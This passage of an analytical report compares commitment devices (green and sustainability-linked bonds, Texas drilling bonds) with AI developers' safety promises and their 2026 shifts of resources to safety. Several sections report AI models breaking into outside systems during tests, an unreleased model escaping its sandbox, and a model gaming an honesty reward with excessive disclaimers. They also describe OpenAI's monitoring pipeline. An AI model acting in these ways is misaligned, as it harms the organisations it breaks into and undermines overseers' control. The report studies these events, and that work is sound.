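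The projects themselves were probably too small to produce these changes. The average bond raised $260 million, less than 1% of the average issuer's assets of $33.5 billion. Flammer concluded that the bonds signalled a wider commitment to the environment, and that the improvements came from that commitment.

Companies that issue green bonds may have differed from other companies from the start. Flammer acknowledged that companies do not issue these bonds at random and that she could find no natural experiment to solve this problem. Matching can account for past ratings and emissions but not for private plans. A power company that had already decided to close its coal plants might issue a green bond and then become cleaner, without the bond having caused the improvement.

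This makes it hard to tell whether green bonds cause companies to improve, but it matters much less when deciding which companies to trust. Someone comparing two companies with similar records could have used a certified green bond to predict which would do better. The prediction would stop working if a regulator made every company issue one, or if issuing them became so rewarding that careless companies did it too.

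### Bonds with a penalty for missing a target

A sustainability-linked bond lets the borrower spend the money on anything, but the borrower promises to pay investors more interest if it misses a stated target. This is a tied-hands commitment with the penalty written into a contract, so it should be stronger than climate targets that companies can drop without notice.

The penalty for missing a target is often small. GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds* reports the argument that the extra interest, often 0.25 percentage points, is too little to matter to borrowers or investors. *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (2024) estimates the average chance of missing the target at between 14% and 39% and concludes that companies choose easy targets. However, a 39% chance of missing is not negligible. Investors accept a yield 0.01 to 0.02 percentage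 points lower because of the bond's label.

A company that borrows $500 million for ten years on these terms saves $50,000 to $100,000 a year from the lower yield, or $500,000 to $1 million in all. If it misses the target, it pays an extra $1.25 million for each year left on the bond. With one year left, the expected penalty is $175,000 to about $490,000, so the company gains on average. With five years left, the expected penalty is $875,000 to $2.4 million, and the company probably loses money.

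The target date therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty, and borrowers choose the date. Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, found that bonds with larger penalties were more likely to have late target dates. Another loophole is the call option, which lets a company that has missed its target repay the bond early and escape the remaining extra interest. Companies with high carbon dioxide emissions were more likely to use such loopholes. The research firm BloombergNEF studied 111 of these bonds and found that issuers could redeem a quarter of them before any penalty began, according to InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties* (2023).

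Lefournier (2023) argued that larger penalties would suit neither borrowers nor investors. A borrower does not want to risk paying much more interest when the bond barely lowers its cost of borrowing. An investor who bought the bond to support emissions cuts would earn more if the company failed to make them.

Bond buyers seem to read the terms. *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* finds that prices depend strongly on the size of the possible penalty and finds no sign of mispricing. The rating agencies that rewarded companies for announcing climate targets had less reason to be careful because they had no money at stake. Most of the public is closer to the agencies' position than to the bond buyers'.

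There is also evidence in favour of these bonds. In *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024) found that companies cut their emissions about seven percentage points a year faster after issuing them than non-issuers did. This difference is large enough to make promises of later action hard to dismiss as empty. But the issuers volunteered, as Flammer's did, so comparing them with non-issuers cannot by itself show that the penalty made them act. Companies that already expected to cut their emissions would have been the most willing to accept a penalty.

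These results also don't show which kind of bond works better. Flammer measured emissions relative to assets over several years and used closely matched companies, so her 13% can't be compared with Berrada and colleagues' seven points a year. Both kinds of issuer became cleaner than the companies they were compared with. The terms of the bond seem to matter more than whether the commitment is to spend now or to pay later. Certification made a visible difference to green bonds, while late dates and early repayment can make the penalty on a sustainability-linked bond almost meaningless.

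### Drilling bonds in Texas

Oil and gas companies in the United States have to plug their wells and clean up the land when production ends. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition*, a law review article, describes this as a bargain in which companies profit now in exchange for promising expensive repairs later, and says the bargain has proved hard to enforce. A company that goes bankrupt before doing the repairs can leave the state with orphan wells, which have no solvent owner to plug them.

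Economists call a company judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter such a company, because the company cannot lose more than it has. The Hamilton Project (2023) points out that this is a particular problem in natural gas, where most producers are small or medium-sized. Since the 1920s, the federal government has therefore required producers on public land to post a bond before they drill.

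The operator can usually buy a surety bond by paying an insurer a premium in advance. The insurer must then pay the state a fixed sum if the operator fails to clean up. Unlike collateral in most loans, the bond protects people who never chose to deal with the operator.

Texas passed a law in 2001 that extended bonding to all its oil and gas producers. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the law's staggered introduction to measure its effects. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months and operators could not change them, so the order in which they had to comply was more or less random.

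Output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of producers once the bond requirement applied to them. Licence renewals in the three years before and the three years after had no measurable effect on output, which suggests that the bond requirement caused the fall. Many of the smallest producers left the industry.

| Size of producer | Year before the requirement | Year it took effect | Year after |
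|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Closures in the following year were lower than before the requirement, so some of these producers may have been close to leaving anyway. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

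The number of wells orphaned by producers that closed fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter, and blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

These environmental results come mainly from comparing Texas before and after the law. This is weaker evidence than the staggered renewals provide, because something else could have changed at the same time. Boomhower checked the other rules that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. He also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no similar change in the law. In that comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was smaller but still large, at 51%, and the fall in the share of departing producers that left orphan wells was almost the same as before.

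Because the law applied to every company, careful ones could not opt in while others stayed out, as they could with green bonds. This makes Boomhower's study much better evidence that committing money in advance changes outcomes. Part of the change, though, came from the producers with the worst environmental records leaving the market, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), and part came from better practices that reduced violations. Both helped people living near the wells, but whether a bond makes a developer more trustworthy is a different question from whether it drives out a rival.

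A compulsory bond cannot show the public which companies are careful. In Texas, insurers judged this and set premiums according to each producer's finances and safety history. The public did not need to know that the bonds existed, and Boomhower did not measure whether Texans trusted the industry more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which concerns advanced AI, cites his study as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

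The bonds seem to have worked even though they were small. Texas requires operators to post $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more, according to LegalFix's copy of the statute, *Section 91.1042. Blanket Bond*. The smallest fifth of producers had annual revenue below about $26,600 in 2010 dollars, so even the lowest bond equaled roughly a year's revenue for them. A producer with 100 wells posted only $2,500 a well, and the largest producers barely reacted, much like the trustees with small deposits in Bracht and Feltovich's experiment.

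A bond, or "hostage" in Raub's terms, can influence the conduct of some companies that post it and still be far too small to compensate the victims for the damage. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* puts the cost of plugging and cleaning up Texas's wells at $37.9 billion, against $565 million in bonds, less than 2% of the cost. *Managing Environmental Liability* finds that required bonds are lower than the average actual plugging cost in 11 of the 13 states it examines.

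Companies can also pass the duty to plug wells on to others. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas wells change hands often, and that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to low-revenue companies. The transferred wells keep producing similar amounts but are less likely to be plugged. The size of Texas's blanket bonds depends on how many wells an operator has, not on the wells' age or the operator's ability to pay for cleanup. A large producer can therefore sell a worn-out well to a company much less able to pay for plugging it, without the state necessarily holding any more money to cover the cost.

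## What became of AI developers' promises

Texas required drillers to post a bond before they could drill. AI developers' best-known safety promises had no similar backing, so a developer that broke one faced only the consequences that its staff, customers, journalists or governments chose to impose. Three cases are old enough to show what happened: OpenAI's pledge of computing power, Anthropic's pledge to pause, and the commitments that 16 companies made to the White House.

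### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its new team was a promise of later action, although it looked like up-front resourcing because the company said it had already secured the compute. OpenAI handed none of it over at the time and published no schedule for doing so. It kept allocating its compute every quarter, and the team depended on those decisions.

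OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Managers had routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. Most of these sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the team had been short of chips from the start.

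Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in April 2026. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Farrow and Marantz thought the promised 20% could have been worth more than $1 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

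How far OpenAI fell short depends on what it had promised. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody ever told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and tripled it every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700. Over four years, that would total 4,000 unit-years, where a unit-year is one unit running for one year.

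| Reading of the pledge | Unit-years owed | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the original capacity in each year | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of the original capacity in each year | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's total capacity | 800 | 20% |

The last reading ignores the words "secured to date", but many people would understand "20% of its compute" that way. The gap between the readings comes from growth in capacity. If capacity had stayed at 100, the first reading would have required 5% of the total and the other two 20%.

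On the narrowest reading, OpenAI could also have left most of its contribution until the fourth year, and nobody could have proved a breach before July 2027. It could have given 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth, when 17 units would have been about 0.6% of its capacity.

In this example, the 1% to 2% of compute that the New Yorker's sources described comes to between 40 and 80 unit-years over the full four years. That is at least twice what the narrowest reading of the promise requires and, at the upper end, all that the second reading requires. The team had good reason to feel cheated, but the wording was so loose that OpenAI might have kept its promise to the letter while giving them 2% of its compute.

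OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment. That summer, five senators wrote to the company about its safety practices. Their letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, asked OpenAI to describe its steps towards the 20% or else give the percentage it was actually dedicating. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise, which he described as covering safety-related research over multiple years. Altman then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported.

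The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but also expected many teams to contribute, so it never promised the whole 20% to one team. However, it promised the compute for controlling superintelligent systems and described this work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If any safety work counts, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it was already doing.

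According to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, when Leike complained to OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better chips for profitable work, which the company disputes.

Leike also told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If so, OpenAI got much of the benefit when it made the pledge, before it had to provide most of the resources. This is the pattern behind time inconsistency, although Murati's reported answer suggests that at least one executive doubted the pledge from the beginning.

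OpenAI could have made the pledge much harder to evade by giving the team control of a fixed set of machines on the first day. The team would then not have needed Sutskever to argue for its share. Kahn's sources said he was the only member with enough influence to do so, and that the team lost that influence when he left.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was about stopping development rather than spending money. In September 2023 it became the first AI developer to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic described the policy as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause catastrophes unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood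 this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

The policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, which could easily happen in a close race.

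On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise altogether. It kept the protections it already had, including those meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. But it turned several stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not necessarily follow alone. One was security strong enough to prevent a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy.

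Anthropic replaced the promise with a published list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a Risk Report every three to six months. It does not regard the goals as hard commitments, and it will grade its own progress towards them.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that dangerous capabilities were much harder to measure than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. The second was that American politics had turned against regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged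 the highest level of security "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and the officer responsible for the policy, stressed competition. He told Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*) that the company had hoped its promises would lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had come. He argued that if Anthropic stopped training advanced models while others continued, it would have no "real credibility to talk about risks at all". He told Time, in an interview PC Gamer quoted, that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

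Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, argued that the promise put pressure on staff to play down what Anthropic's models could do, because a finding of danger could force the company to pause. He also thought that people work harder towards goals they can reach. Transformer quotes his comparison to a runner, who does better by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

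Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer piece, accepted that Anthropic's reasoning made sense on its own terms, since holding back one dangerous model does little good if a rival releases another. But he objected to Anthropic's claim that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, and thought "will not" was more accurate. In his view, Anthropic, which had seemed the developer most committed to safety, had admitted that voluntary promises do not work.

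Hashim's objection is fair for the pause, which Anthropic could carry out whenever it liked, though at some loss to itself. It is weaker for the strictest security, if RAND is right that nobody can achieve it yet. The reasons also differ in how far they rest on what Anthropic learned after 2023. The trouble with testing seems to have surprised the company, but competition did not, since the escape clause shows that it had thought about reckless rivals from the start. If a developer promises to stop and later says that stopping would put it behind its rivals, it is giving a reason it already had when it made the promise.

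It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke its word. It changed the policy before declaring that any model required a pause, and it had always reserved the right to make exceptions. But Williams and Freund noted that many people had taken the promise as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asked how far the company had broken promises or benefited from people who relied on them. He also pointed out that Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when it made the commitments. In Vanberg's experiment, people gave almost no weight to promises that somebody else had made.

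Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought an honest admission was better than a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would attract less scrutiny. They also expected a Risk Report to alarm the public less than a pause would.

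One of their suggestions was that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for the goals in its roadmap. This would move the policy somewhat closer to committing resources in advance. A company may be unable to promise that it will solve a security problem, but it can assign 50 engineers to the problem whatever its competitors do.

The old promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says the promise led it to build better classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and to introduce a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the classifiers exist and took effort to build. Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on them.

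Criticism returned in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the dropped promise. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Later that month Anthropic delayed its next training run, although it was no longer committed to doing so.

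### Promises made at the White House

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Their commitments included promises to test their models for dangers, protect the models' weights, report on safety and share information about risks.

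In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well companies had kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones, using the White House text's wording, and scored each company 1 or 0 on each. A company scored 1 if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and commitment and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

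OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months earlier. The average was about 53%.

A company that scored zero on a commitment may have kept it but published nothing, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A score of 1 isn't proof of good conduct. Wang and colleagues left out leaks and news reports, so what Kahn's sources said about OpenAI's compute could not lower the company's score. They also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

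The results for individual promises tell us more than the totals.

| Promise | Companies out of 16 with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses of their models | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
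| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies mostly kept the promises that required little of them or helped them sell. Wang and colleagues thought market forces clearly explained why all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities. All 16 also got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a government institute, but there was no clear evidence that members shared information about risks there. A careless company would do both as readily as a careful one, so neither is much evidence that a company is careful.

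Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, and the lower figure fits the company scores better. Secrecy may explain part of this result, since a company that describes its defences in detail may help attackers. Secrecy cannot explain the next-lowest average, 34% for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, because companies were supposed to do this by offering rewards, which outsiders must know about for them to work.

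Of the 30 promises, the one to empower trust and safety teams is the closest to a commitment of resources. To get the point, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection got it, both for the authority they had given their teams, such as a role in checking models before launch. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, did not.

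Another promise, to advance safety research, was so vague that almost any research would have satisfied it. The 2023 signatories also limited their commitments to future models more powerful than existing ones, so the commitments required very little of a company that built nothing stronger. Wang and colleagues called for precise promises that state what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and for companies to report on their progress after six months. They also wanted companies to say what they had done differently because of the commitments, which the researchers' scores could not measure.

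In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary safety pact at the White House. President Trump called it "almost a constitution". The pact is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Under the pact, advanced laboratories are to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. When reporters asked how the government would check compliance, the White House gave no direct answer.

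Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, told the Los Angeles Times that the pact lacked the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that the 2023 commitments contained. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said it was "no substitute for hard law". Wang and colleagues scored companies on the 2023 commitments, but outsiders would struggle to do the same for the pact because it contains so little to check.

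### What breaking a promise has cost

One reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, who had experience with voluntary promises in other industries, gave several reasons not to dismiss them as empty. A company that abandons a promise looks hypocritical to the public, regulators and its own employees. It may face claims of deceptive advertising if it used the promise to sell a product, or of misleading shareholders if its shares trade publicly. The teams and procedures it has set up are hard to remove. Voluntary measures also often become law.

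Wildeford also described a legal risk in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company has been negligent. Once most developers follow a safety practice, a developer that ignores it and causes harm may find it harder to defend itself.

But Wildeford also wrote that companies can withdraw from these commitments whenever they like and face "minimal immediate repercussions". In 2018, after its employees protested, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2021 it took part in a $1.2 billion contract with Israel that critics saw as a step back towards such work. It later dismissed employees who protested against the contract, and in 2025 it removed the promise, citing competition and world politics.

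Employees seem to have punished OpenAI more than anyone else. Kahn reported that, besides Sutskever and Leike, at least six safety researchers left in the months before May 2024, and one of them said he had "gradually lost trust" in the company's leaders. The compute pledge was only one of several possible reasons for the departures. Still, breaking a promise that helps retain staff can lead them to leave, and they can see a breach long before the public does.

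Departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned, which is partly why Kahn's sources stayed anonymous. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the rule. The company later told senators it would stop enforcing most of these agreements. In the earlier calculation, the rule made a broken promise less likely to be detected if only insiders could check it, and so lowered the expected penalty for breaking it.

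Government did little to add to that penalty. The senators' questions led to a letter that restated the promise, and the administration that took office in 2025 asked less of developers than its predecessor had. After the September 2026 signing, the Federal Trade Commission said it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible dangers to consumers, not over broken promises. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI did shift resources to safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

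The legal risks are real in principle, but the law is hard to apply to promises as vague as these. To decide whether OpenAI had misled anyone about the 20%, a court would have to choose between readings that differ by a factor of 40 in the example above. The negligence argument is also weaker if courts judge a developer by what its competitors do, because the standard may fall when they all back away from their promises. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

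The argument that new teams and procedures are hard to remove has mixed support. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it dropped the promise that had led to them, but OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. This may be because Anthropic had built its safeguards into products that customers were already using, while no product yet depended on the Superalignment team's research.

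The prediction that voluntary measures would become law has partly come true. The laws that followed Anthropic's framework require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer can no longer quietly abandon that practice, though it can still change what it promises to do.

Anthropic announced and explained its decision to drop its promise, so critics could react the same day. OpenAI's shortfall became public only through anonymous sources, and the company has never admitted it. The companies that Jiang and colleagues studied had the same incentive to keep quiet about missed climate targets.

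Breaking future promises may have more serious consequences. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, which they did not in 2023, so public shareholders may be able to sue if the company misleads them about a safety commitment. Its lawyers may respond by making the next promise vaguer.

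## Resources AI developers moved to safety in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026 and moved staff or computing power to safety. They took many of these steps only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. But Anthropic had moved some engineers months earlier, and it says no incident prompted the delay it announced on 30 November.

### Before the July incidents

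In early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company was becoming exposed to attack faster than it was building defences. The company described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

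Anthropic also gave up some training time. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April it stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks from which a model learns by trial and error, for about a month so that staff could check them. The staff found problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

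Anthropic's security drive is close to up-front resourcing, since staff did the work before any of the July incidents. But early, heavy spending on safety can still go to the wrong precautions. Anthropic admitted that the drive had missed tests run by third parties, which is where the trouble started. Its models got into three organisations' systems from a test environment that an outside partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

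### OpenAI's pause and its monitoring

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down.

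OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold afterwards, and many other jobs could not restart until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI's new monitoring is a running cost. Small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive AI systems to investigate. In the most serious cases, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

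The overhead of about 20% is a share of only the compute being monitored, so it is not comparable to OpenAI's 20% pledge of 2023. If the monitored work took up 30% of OpenAI's compute (an invented figure), the monitoring would use the equivalent of 6% of the company's total. Sam Altman has described OpenAI's spending of compute on safety too vaguely for anyone to hold the company to it. He told the journalist Alex Heath, in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to monitoring and to alignment research, which tries to make models behave as intended.

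OpenAI wrote that its security changes had come at "great cost". Experts told Fortune that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares at trillion-dollar valuations. The higher estimate is 0.0015% of $1 trillion. The delays to research may have cost far more, but OpenAI gave no figure for them in its announcement.

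### Anthropic's pause and its later delay

Anthropic also paused some training after the July incidents, but outsiders did not learn of it for weeks. On 19 August Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Twelve days later the company disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had probably already stopped part of its training when Constantin's report appeared. The two statements don't flatly conflict, because Anthropic's earlier position, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), was that advancing capabilities gave it no immediate reason to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

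Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei's reason was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

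METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it does not, Anthropic would make nearly 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did at the old pace, assuming the new pace otherwise continued.

Mathur reported that the first staff Anthropic moved to safety came mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and that the more than 100 who followed include senior technical leaders. In six weeks, 100 people do as much work as one person does in between 11 and 12 years. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

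Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

In the filing for its share sale on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software developer, treats this as the same delay that Amodei announced in November. That is plausible but not certain. The filing is better evidence of a delay than Amodei's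 essay, because a company that makes false statements in a prospectus risks legal action.

### Timing, reversibility and visibility

A developer can commit resources after one incident but before it deploys its next system. OpenAI's August pause, for example, came after the Hugging Face hack but before the release of the models whose training it stopped. The table therefore shows whether each step came before or after the July incidents.

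| Step | Before or after the July incidents? | Can it be reversed? | What can outsiders see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers | Before | Yes, and most teams had met the criteria to return by early summer | Mainly Anthropic's own account |
| OpenAI's two-week pause | After | No, the two weeks are gone | Mainly OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI's extra monitoring | After | Yes, OpenAI can switch it off | Outside assessors can examine it, within limits |
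| OpenAI's hold on its GPT-6.1 Astra model | After, but before full release | Yes, by releasing the model | Customers know whether they can use it |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | After, though Anthropic says no incident prompted it | Only the part still ahead | Anthropic's account, perhaps backed by its filing |
| Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 staff | After, with the same explanation | Yes | Evaluators inside the company could count them |
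| Anthropic's 14-day wait | After | Yes | Anthropic has announced no outside check |

Most of the steps are easy to reverse. Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing the Guardian, reported that OpenAI would not tell reporters when its slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace.

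Holding back a finished model is the easiest step to check, because outsiders can see that the product is unavailable. OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI still cited the model as one it was holding back in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. However, only insiders can judge whether safety is the real reason for the hold.

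Outside assessors may make the other steps easier to check. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups, as Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

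A count of safety staff would still not show whether the same number of people were doing better or worse work than before. OpenAI, for example, split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biological and cyber threats into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* also gives the case for the change, which is that a central team's warnings can be filed away and ignored, while analysts who sit beside the engineers may get more done.

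Much of the spending in 2026 went to security, which protects a developer's own secrets and reduces the risk that its models will hack someone else. A careless developer would also want much of this security, especially after an embarrassing break-in, so the spending is weak evidence that a developer is careful.

### The first Claude

An earlier sacrifice by Anthropic fits the theory better. It had a working version of its first Claude model in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, several months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. CSET's brief counted the delay as a costly signal because Anthropic gave up revenue it could have earned from an earlier release.

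In 2022, Anthropic held back a product it could have sold, and no break-in had forced it to. In November 2026, it delayed a model that did not yet exist, three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so any lost revenue was further off. But in 2022 Anthropic was a young company with few customers and may have had commercial reasons to wait. In both cases, outsiders had to rely on the company's own explanation.

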